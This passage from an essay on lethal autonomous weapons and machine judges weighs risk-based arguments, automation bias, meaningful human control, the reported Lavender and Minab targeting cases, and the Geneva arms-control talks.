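| | 100 | 2.4% | 2.4 |

Both machines would kill about six civilians instead of ten. Machine A makes every resident safer, so the army can tell each of them that it chose the machine for her sake. Machine B more than doubles the risk to 100 residents, perhaps farm workers whose long-handled tools it misclassifies as rifles, while making their neighbours safer. The army therefore can't tell the farm workers that it chose Machine B for their sake. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths has no reason to prefer either machine, but Applbaum's principle supports only Machine A.

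Simpson and Müller discuss a similar contrast drawn by the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. A government could halve everyone's risk, which would leave 20 deaths. Or it could cut the risk to 1 in 19 million for most people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for an unlucky million, which would leave 11. Lenman objects to the option with fewer deaths because he thinks anyone who imposes a risk must aim to protect each person affected. Simpson and Müller believe autonomous weapons can meet this standard. An army that sends machines removes all the risk to its own soldiers but only some of the risk to enemy civilians, and nobody in either group is worse off. But they treat the civilians as a single group, and Machine B shows that a lower average risk is not enough.

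Even Machine A may kill someone who would otherwise have lived, for example by mistaking a shopkeeper's umbrella for a weapon when no soldier would have. If Applbaum's principle ruled out every policy that turned out badly for somebody, it would rule out a vaccine that saved thousands of people and killed one through a rare reaction. The principle therefore has to be about the risks people face before the outcome is known. By that measure, it can be true that the army made the shopkeeper safer, even though it is also true that its machine killed her.

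The risk assigned to a person in advance also depends on what the army has tried to find out. If it has measured only the average error rate, it may believe it has Machine A when it has Machine B. An army that claims to act for everyone's sake should therefore look for the people its machine is most likely to mistake for fighters.

A harder problem for Pfaff is that a more precise weapon is worse for enemy soldiers. They are safer facing a tired gunner who often misses. A few might gain, such as a wounded man whom the machine recognises as harmless, but most face a greater risk, so it isn't true that the weapon puts nobody at greater risk. Applbaum's principle can show that an army respects bystanders, but not that it respects the soldiers it is trying to kill, whose dignity critics such as Heyns also want to protect.

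Machine A, like Simpson and Müller's dam, makes people safer only if they would have been in danger anyway. Pfaff himself warns in The Strategy Bridge that these weapons, if done wrong, could encourage governments to use force when peaceful alternatives are available.

### Machines without rage or fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, is the best-known advocate of the view that a machine could be safer for civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he predicted that robots would eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do, though never perfectly. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot at once because waiting could get him killed. An army can risk losing a robot, so it can make the robot hold fire until it has clearly identified the figure. Engineers can also leave out anger and fear, and give the robot sensors that work through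 walls. The robot could also record what the soldiers around it do, which might deter them from committing crimes.

Arkin also hopes that robots would avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress ignore information that contradicts what they already believe. He says this probably contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Those who were very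 angry were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

These discouraging figures support Arkin's claim that anger is dangerous. But the survey did not measure how often soldiers unlawfully killed civilians, which anyone comparing soldiers with machines would need to know.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never ruled by hatred or panic, and that no such soldier exists. Thomsen, who defended automated sentencing, had similar doubts about judges. Heller is right that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, but it requires equally realistic assumptions about the machines.

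Three years after his first article, Arkin described his own system in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* as a prototype that he had tested only in simulation. He thought there might be a moral duty to use robots if they did better than soldiers, but he expected this to happen "not soon and not easily", and he supported a moratorium on deploying them in the meantime. He later suggested limiting them to wars between states and to narrow tasks such as countering snipers.

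Others have drawn a bolder conclusion from Arkin's work. *War criminality* (2022), a paper by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, reports that some opponents of new rules consider any prohibition morally counterproductive. That conclusion would follow if the machines were already known to be safer, but Arkin claimed only that they could become so.

### MacIntosh on the rule of law

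Duncan MacIntosh, a Canadian philosopher, thinks that anyone who values the rule of law should welcome machines. The argument of MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, goes roughly like this:

1. Under the rule of law, the same principles apply impartially to everyone.
2. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, so they apply those principles unevenly.
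3. People could build machines that apply them without these failings.
4. The rule of law therefore requires people to automate the law as far as they can.

Biased people would write the programs, but MacIntosh hopes they would be better at writing them than at enforcing the law. Unlike a policeman in a riot, a programmer can work slowly, far from any danger, while colleagues and interested groups check what she has written.

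MacIntosh's most persuasive example is a civil war. Suppose a foreign government wants to help one side win but fears that, because of past religious conflicts, that side's fighters will also use any weapons it gives them to take revenge on the other side. He suggests that the government might do better to send autonomous weapons that it has programmed itself. Pfaff values human discretion because it allows compassion, but it allows cruelty just as much, and for a civilian family on the other side, a vengeful fighter's freedom to depart from his instructions is much more of a threat than a source of mercy.

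MacIntosh is less convincing about courts. He imagines a machine judge that picks at random from the interpretations offered by the two sides, then searches past cases for an argument to support its choice. If it can't find one, it tries another interpretation. He thinks people who didn't know how it worked might find its verdicts plausible, since "good enough is all that law ever is". They might, but the person who lost would get an argument that had no influence on the result. Posner also accepted that some cases come down to a coin toss, but he wanted a human to decide them so that people could argue with her.

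MacIntosh also concedes that understanding the law includes knowing when to break it, so a machine that always obeyed would not fully understand it. In a note he allows that a judge may have to feel something when she passes sentence, because she is expressing the community's disapproval, but he thinks it may be better to carry out a necessary killing coldly. This reverses Pfaff's order, in which machine killing is worse than machine punishment. It also fits the two cases, since passing sentence condemns someone and killing an enemy soldier usually doesn't.

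### Compassion and refusing orders

Machines lack pity as well as rage. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) argued that pity protects civilians independently of the law, and that fully autonomous weapons would remove this protection. This is true, but it doesn't show that civilians would be less safe overall. In the worked example, the 1% risk from human soldiers already accounts for soldiers who held their fire out of pity. If a machine really does reduce the risk to 0.6%, civilians are safer with it despite the loss of pity.

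That answer works only if the army wants to spare civilians. In *The Dangerous Future of Killer Robots* (2012), Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, worried about rulers who want to kill civilians. His example was Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president. Even Assad had to consider that his troops might reach a breaking point. With drones programmed to fire on any group of more than five people, he would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral".

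Soldiers' consciences are an unreliable protection, and many of Assad's troops did obey him. Makers could also program a robot to refuse some orders. But Arkin lists the army's possible reluctance to allow this among the objections to his proposal, and a ruler planning a massacre would be even more reluctant. He could have the same few lines of code removed from every robot, but he would have to persuade or frighten his soldiers one by one.

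Arkin's focus on rage also leaves out cold, systematic killing. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers often murder people out of hatred or fear, but point out that some of the worst killing in history was of this other kind. In the Second Boer War, British forces swept the countryside for guerrillas like a shooting party, and measured their success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, wounded or captured. They also cleared away anything that might help the guerrillas, including women and children. Renic and Schwarz argue that such systems put people into fixed categories and give them no chance to show that they don't belong there. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on their work and warns that people may lose moral skills as killing becomes routine.

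Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians supports this criticism. It includes revenge and recklessness, but also ethnic cleansing, punishing a population to control it, and killing civilians because it helps to win the war. He says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence. That may be so, but a leader who thinks this way can still use machines to kill civilians. Whether a machine makes civilians safer therefore depends on who controls it, and an army that develops one for good reasons can't be sure that less scrupulous governments won't copy it.

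### Evidence from the courts

Researchers have compared people with programs most thoroughly in decisions about bail. A judge has to decide whether a defendant will wait for his trial at home or in jail. In the American courts that researchers studied, the law requires her to base this decision on a prediction of what he would do if released, such as miss his court date or commit another crime. Later events can show whether a prediction was right, which makes bail easier to study than sentencing.

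It is hard to compare a program's decisions with a judge's, because when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody finds out how he would have behaved if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got round part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later behaviour was therefore known, and had a program choose which of them to jail until it was jailing as many people as the strict judges did. The program chose better than the strict judges. In simulations based on New York City's records, it could have reduced crime by up to about a quarter without jailing any more people.

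*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* later used data from actual bail decisions to examine what happens when judges receive a program's advice and are free to ignore it, which a simulation can't show. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their choices to overrule it were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

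Those few judges give Pfaff some support, since they apparently noticed something the program missed. But most judges who thought they knew better than the program were mistaken, and a defendant can't choose which kind of judge he gets.

The program's advantage is sometimes small. *Machine assisted decision making* tested ordinary people on real cases, using a tool that was only slightly more accurate than judges. The tool's advice had little effect on their predictions. They were no more likely to follow it when the researchers told them after each case what the defendant had actually done.

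As Thomsen pointed out, court records don't show whether a sentence was just, so none of this shows that a program would sentence a burglar better than a judge would.

### Evidence from war

Telling a farmer from a fighter is more like predicting than sentencing, because the answer is factually right or wrong. In principle, researchers could therefore compare soldiers and machines as they have compared judges and programs. They would need to know how many civilians were at risk in similar attacks by soldiers and by machines, and how many of them each attacked by mistake. They would also need separate results for different groups of civilians, in case the machine resembled Machine B.

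The public data fall far short of this. Governments, UN missions and monitoring groups such as Airwars publish counts of civilians killed in wars, but the counts rarely include how a weapon selected its target or how many people nearby survived. Lists of mistakes, including recent ones involving targeting software, have the same limitation. If one weapon has killed twenty civilians and another five, the first may still be safer if the army used it a hundred times as often.

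Simpson and Müller observed in 2015 that scientists on both sides were mostly offering their best estimates. Arkin thought the machines would probably put civilians at less risk than soldiers do, and the British roboticist Noel Sharkey thought the opposite. AI has improved greatly since then, and a modern system may well be better than a tired soldier at telling a hoe from a rifle. But a farmer may carry a rifle to protect his sheep, so the system must also judge whether the person carrying it is a combatant.

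Kleinberg and colleagues could not observe whether jailed defendants would have come to court. A similar problem is worse in war, where a man who has been killed can't prove that he was a farmer. If an army records everyone its weapon kills as a fighter, the weapon will appear never to make a mistake. People also may not learn whether a soldier was right to hold his fire. Armies could avoid these problems by testing soldiers and machines in the same scenes staged with actors, but actors may not behave like terrified villagers.

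Human Rights Watch's *Robots Aren't Better Soldiers than Humans* (2020) noted that none of the nine UN meetings on autonomous weapons since 2014 had spent much time on whether better programming could be the solution. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that technical fixes are inadequate on their own. It is at least as likely that the diplomats at those meetings neglected something they needed to know.

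### Whether better results answer the complaint

Even if perfect data showed that an army had built Machine A, people would disagree about what this proved. Kahn thinks respecting human dignity in war basically means fighting as a responsible soldier would. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, this means attacking only when militarily necessary, never targeting civilians and keeping accidental harm to them as low as possible. A machine that did all this would meet the standard, regardless of what, if anything, went on inside it.

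Human Rights Watch disagrees. In a report quoted by Common Dreams, it says the dignity objection "is not focused on the systems generating the wrong outcomes" and would remain even if the weapons made no errors. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics admit, at least in some restricted settings, but that there is still something wrong with letting them do so.

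Pfaff seems to agree with Sparrow about this more than his verdict suggests. He says that using a safer weapon shows respect even if the machine has "mediated, if not broken" the interpersonal relationship. But this is a different kind of respect from the one he began with. A man who pays for his mother to live in an excellent care home acts for her sake, but if she complains that he never visits, he can't answer her by pointing to the quality of her care. She may still be better off there than in a worse home that he visited every day.

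The same is true of the town. If it is a disadvantage to have a machine decide whether you live or die, then Machine A imposes that disadvantage on all 1,000 civilians, and Pfaff can't say that it is never to their disadvantage. He would do better to rely on Applbaum's version of the test, which asks whether anyone is worse off "on balance". Most people would surely accept a machine's decision if it reduced their risk from 1% to 0.6%. For them the lower risk outweighs the complaint without answering it. Enemy soldiers don't get this benefit, because the machine usually makes them less safe.

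It matters in practice whether better results answer the complaint or only outweigh it. If they answer it, an army has no moral reason to prefer a human decision when soldiers and machines are equally safe for civilians. If they only outweigh it, the army should let a human decide whenever this puts no one in greater danger, and should look for ways to combine the machine's accuracy with a real human decision.

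## What counts as human control

People often approve things without deciding them. Someone who ticks "I agree" under forty pages of terms and conditions, for example, accepts every clause without considering any of them. If a moral agent must decide whether to penalize or kill someone, a person has to consider the decision before approving it.

A use of force or a penalty is under human control when it counts as a human being's decision. The relation premise, in its repaired form, requires a decider who could discover a reason not to harm this particular person. She needs information about him, time to think about it, and both the power and the willingness to refuse. One way to check whether she met these conditions is to consider what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a drone operator approves an attack on a man in a field. His fate depended on her judgement if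 she would have noticed and refused had he been waving a white shirt, but her approval made no difference to him if the attack would have gone ahead anyway.

### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

A mother who gives her son a bank card can approve each payment on her phone before it goes through. She can let payments go through automatically unless she cancels within a few seconds of getting an alert. Or she can set limits beforehand, such as £20 a week and no gambling sites, and let him spend within them without her involvement.

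Armies can control weapons in the same ways. They can require approval, so that software proposes a target and the weapon attacks only if a human agrees. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". They say a human is "on the loop" when she has a veto, meaning that the weapon attacks unless she stops it. A commander can also set limits beforehand on the area, the period and the kinds of target, and the weapon then attacks whatever fits them.

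Approval and veto differ most when the human does nothing. When the mother falls asleep, the payment goes through if she only gets an alert, but not if it needs her approval. Likewise, if an operator is too overwhelmed to respond, a weapon she can only veto will kill people, while one that needs her approval won't. The weapon she can only veto is still an autonomous weapon, since it can attack without anyone intervening.

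A human who sets limits beforehand decides before the facts of the case exist, which is the fault Pfaff found in machine judges. But a mother who spends an evening choosing sensible limits may have more control over her son's spending than one who taps "approve" all day during meetings. How much control a person has therefore doesn't depend only on whether they set limits beforehand or approve each decision.

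### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in the 2010s. They meant that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and be morally responsible for them. Many governments liked the phrase, but nobody had said exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started by observing that a human can be in the loop without controlling anything, for example if her job is to press a button whenever a light comes on.

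They propose two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate responding to facts with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a targeting system tracks the presence of children only if it would detect them when they are there and would not report them when they are not. When it detects children, it must also change what it does in the way the people behind it would want.

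The second condition, "tracing", is that the system's actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that other people may rightly hold her responsible. She need not be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to steer, but his responsibility for the crash traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

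For a weapon to be under human control, the same person must understand both what it can do and that they are responsible for its use. Suppose the programmers know that a weapon confuses shovels with rifles, but assume that avoiding farms is the army's job. The commander accepts that it is her job, but thinks the weapon can tell shovels from rifles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that nobody controls the weapon, even though everyone meant well.

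Their account takes a middle position in a dispute about timing. Asaro and others hold that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, a writer on military law, thinks that following proper targeting procedures before launching the weapon can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that procedures will help a commander who doesn't understand her weapon. They also suggest simplifying the surroundings, as a city might by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. An army could do the same by using a weapon only where there are no civilians.

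This is a good account of when somebody is responsible for what a machine does, but it requires much less than the relation premise. A system may respond to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, and the person who understands it may never have heard of the man it kills. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven even accept that an officer who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. That is sensible, since a getaway driver also controls his car, but it means that meaningful human control guarantees the victim very little.

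Diplomats now use a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It comes from a draft that the 128 states belonging to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have been discussing in Geneva. Le Poidevin (2026) explains in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the measure is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international humanitarian law. Because the control must be "context-appropriate", a ship's gun on the open sea may need less supervision than a drone above a market.

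Article 36 noted that the November 2024 draft gave the phrase some content, including informed legal and moral assessments, predictable systems, and limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation. But the group objected that the draft did not clearly require users to understand the system and its likely effects, a requirement that makes up most of the tracing condition. Without this requirement, a government at war could claim that a glance at a screen was all the control its context allowed.

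### Four cases

| Case | Kind of control | Are tracking and tracing satisfied? | Does a human weigh reasons about the person affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missile defence battery on automatic | Veto | Usually | No, but the target is normally a missile |
| A drone released over an area for an hour | Limits set beforehand | Only if the place and the targets are simple enough | No |
| An analyst who approves a target in seconds | Approval | Doubtful | No |
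| A judge who always follows the software | Approval | Possibly, through the officials who designed it | No |

The anti-missile battery is the easiest case, because its intended targets are missiles, which cannot be wronged. Its crew can understand it well, and the sky above a military base is fairly simple, so a few seconds to veto a launch may be appropriate there. But a battery can mistake an aircraft for a missile. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that it had classified as a missile, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

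The commander who releases the drone marks an area on a map and chooses a target profile, the set of sensor readings that makes an autonomous weapon fire. If the area is empty desert and the profile is the shape and heat of a tank, she knows roughly what will happen, and the drone is not very different from artillery. Over a town, with a profile that fits men carrying rifles, much can change in an hour. A man may surrender in the fortieth minute. If the drone can't recognise this, it will ignore something she would surely care about. Even if it can, she has considered only a description that he happened to fit. Under the diplomats' phrase, she presumably needs more control over the town than over the desert, but the phrase doesn't specify how much more. If she cut the hour to five minutes and had someone watch the pictures and call the drone off when necessary, the drone would be closer to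 artillery with an observer.

Formally, the analyst has more control than either of them, since nobody dies without her approval. But in a few seconds she can check little more than whether the recommendation includes a name and an address. She would have approved the attack even if the man had left his armed group a year ago. She may also not understand why the software picked him, even if she knows that people will hold her responsible, and in that case she doesn't satisfy the tracing condition either. Calling her review "context-appropriate" would only mean that the war was moving too fast for a more thorough one.

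Judge Joe could spend a week on each file and still impose whatever sentence the program recommended, much as lenders followed SCHUFA's scores. The program could be under meaningful human control even though no judge decided the burglar's sentence, since officials may have designed it to respond to their reasons and may answer for the results.

A judge who reads each file and forms her own view before looking at the software's recommendation may also agree with it every time, because the program is excellent. Her record would look just like Joe's. To tell them apart, a court would have to slip in some recommendations that were clearly wrong. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts pictures of guns and knives into X-rays of ordinary bags, and supervisors see who notices.

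### Automation bias

Few people intend to behave like Joe, but many come to do so through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking for themselves.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. All the student participants had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the aid. When it gave an instruction that the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about 65% of the time.

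Professionals also defer to automated suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong, compared with about 82% and 46% for the most experienced. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. They also weren't under the pressure of choosing between hundreds of targets during a war.

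In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among people who knew a lot. A short training course could therefore make an analyst worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

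People don't always defer to machines, and the bail studies suggest that deferring is often wise. If the machine is right more often than its user, accepting every answer will give better results than second-guessing it. But a user who accepts every answer adds nothing to the decision, and nobody should present her as the safeguard.

### Lavender

The best-known allegation of human control in name only concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, described a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value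 as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the report, officers often checked only whether the target was a man.

At that pace an officer could approve sixty people in twenty minutes. If the 10% figure is right, about six of them would be the wrong people.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it was lawful to attack. Both sides therefore agree that the army used Lavender in intelligence work. The 20-second reviews and the error rate are detailed allegations by anonymous officers who took part. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on it.

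### Minab and the strikes on Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision support system, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder reported that AI helped suggest roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Particle News reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but insisted that humans approved the strikes.

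That morning, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. The evidence conflicts on whether AI played any role in the strike.

The UN mission's September report found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It also faulted the failure to update the targeting database. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Cooper had conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but the Pentagon had not published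 it by late October. Egypt Independent reported that Central Command, which Cooper leads, had held an initial version since April.

Everything else about the inquiry comes from people speaking anonymously. In March they told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as a military target. Investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but officials thought human error more likely. A week later, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited sources who also blamed people, saying they had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti thought AI might have prevented the disaster, since an internet search could have found the school.

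In October, Bloomberg's sources gave a different account, saying that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day and that some staff at Central Command trusted those recommendations too much. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (Ardent, 2026) relays this account, along with claims that the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes and that specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. According to Crust News's description of Bloomberg's reporting, the unpublished report blames flawed intelligence, outdated images and an overreliance on AI.

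These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. People apparently let the database go out of date, and Maven may then have turned the old entry into a recommendation that other people trusted. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes roughly this argument, that even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it could have sped up the decision based on it and left less room for checks. But people can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had relied on old maps. Until the Pentagon publishes its evidence, the allegation that AI contributed to the Minab strike is plausible but unproven.

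There is less doubt that a human approved the attack. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered the attack. But satellite images reviewed by The New York Times showed a sports field painted on the asphalt, new public entrances, and blue and pink walls. The target was a fixed building on an old list, not an emergency, so someone had time to check it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

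A mistake about the facts doesn't by itself violate the relation premise, since a judge may listen carefully to a defendant and still convict the wrong man. A strike would violate it if nobody asked who was in the building. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and added AI checks of its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These checks may well catch the error the next time a school is listed as a target. But if officers trust the checks as some of them reportedly trusted the recommendation, they will have better information without any more control than before.

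### A decision or a signature

Approval satisfies the relation premise if the person approving knows something about the people who will be harmed, has time to consider them, and would refuse if she found a good enough reason. A veto can also satisfy it if one operator watches one target for long enough to change her mind, but not if she supervises twenty weapons at once. Limits set beforehand satisfy it only in the rare cases when the commander knows who is in the area and little can change before the attack.

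The analyst who spends only seconds reviewing a machine's decision and the judge who simply copies one both sign a decision they didn't make. In one respect this is worse than what the commander does when she draws a box on the map. She has at least chosen a place and an hour, and other people can ask her to defend that choice. Their signatures make it look as if somebody considered the person affected when nobody did.

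Real approval takes time, and saving time is one of the main reasons armies want this software. But it may take less time than they fear. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. A country that employs thousands of people to compile its target lists could staff that shift.

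## International law on autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

The law of armed conflict restricts whom an army may attack and how, but no treaty or other rule expressly requires a human to decide on each attack. Diplomats in Geneva began discussing in 2014 whether there should be such a rule, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

### The law that already applies

Suppose an officer wants to destroy a truck full of rockets that is parked beside a market. International humanitarian law puts three main duties on her. Under the rule of distinction, she may aim at the truck but not at the stallholders. Under the rule of proportionality, she must not attack if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, she must do what she feasibly can to check that the truck contains rockets, and choose a weapon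 and a time that endanger fewer people. If the truck is staying overnight, for example, she should probably wait until the market closes. She must also call off the attack if she learns that she was wrong.

The main treaty containing these duties is Additional Protocol I of 1977. States that never joined it generally accept the core of all three duties as customary law, which binds them even without the treaty.

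The Protocol's article on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its drafters surely had people in mind. But a commander who releases a drone over an area for an hour has also planned an attack, and the article doesn't specify how much she must know about whoever the drone finds. The three duties concern hitting the right target with enough care. If a machine did that, the soldier it killed would have no obvious legal complaint, even if he has a moral one under the relation premise.

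Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and no outside body checks the result. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the Protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Software makes these reviews harder because a review may be a poor guide to what a weapon will do after an update.

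Policing comes under human rights law, which is much stricter about killing than the law of war. A soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy, but a police officer may use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A police robot would have to do far more than match a man to a target profile. It would have to judge that he is about to kill or gravely injure someone and that nothing short of lethal force will stop him. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee advised states not to develop or use autonomous weapons, in war or in peace, until they had established that using them would respect the right to life.

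The CCW covers only armed conflict. Even a strong new agreement under it would leave police robots to human rights law.

### The Martens clause

Opponents of autonomous weapons also rely on a much vaguer rule, the Martens clause. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, proposed it at a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, when governments could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Later treaties, including Additional Protocol I and the CCW, repeat versions of it.

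Human Rights Watch argued in 2018 that fully autonomous weapons would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, citing opinion surveys as part of its evidence on conscience. A later Ipsos survey, conducted in 28 countries around the end of 2020, found that 61% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure. Among opponents, 66% chose the reason that such weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", which is very close to the intuition Pfaff started from.

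The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, commissioned that poll. Opinion varied between countries, with 73% opposed in Turkey and 56% in favour in India.

People's answers to survey questions about autonomous weapons depend on what else the question mentions. Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments on Americans in 2016. They were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when he told them that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops, and almost all wars would involve both conditions.

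Public conscience is presumably also more than public opinion. In a Red Cross survey published in 2016, 36% of respondents thought it permissible for soldiers to torture a captured enemy for important military information, up from 28% in 1999. Nobody concludes that torture is becoming lawful. If a shift in opinion can't weaken the ban on torture, it is hard to see how a poll alone could create a ban on autonomous weapons.

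The International Court of Justice considered the Martens Clause in 1996, when the General Assembly asked it whether nuclear weapons were lawful. The judges called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but did not rule that every use of nuclear weapons was unlawful. Russia argued in the same case that the clause had become redundant because modern treaties formed a complete code.

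Russia's view seems too dismissive. The clause defeats the argument that a weapon must be lawful because no treaty mentions it, and it gives lawyers a reason to read unclear rules in the more humane way. The surveys are more useful for persuading governments to write a treaty than for proving what the law already requires.

### From the first meeting to resolution 80/57

The CCW dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. Its parties held their first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, a year after Heyns's report. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and consists largely of diplomats and military lawyers. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons.

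In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the United Nations (2025). This wording kept all the parties in the talks because the instrument could still become a treaty or a list of recommendations.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly in New York, where every UN member has a vote and nobody has a veto. Before the first resolution, Egypt's representative told the Assembly's disarmament committee that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill, as the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports. The Assembly has since adopted three resolutions:

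| Resolution | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 | 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 79/62 | 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 80/57 | 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second resolution, according to the United Nations. It set up a new UN forum for discussing autonomous weapons (Human Rights Watch, 2024), where states held open consultations in 2025.

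Resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It affirmed that humanitarian law and human rights law apply to these weapons, and that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It stressed the role of humans in the use of force without defining that role, and acknowledged that new technology could sometimes help protect civilians. Such resolutions are not binding, and a government could vote for this one without wanting a treaty, so there is less support for new law than the 164 votes suggest.

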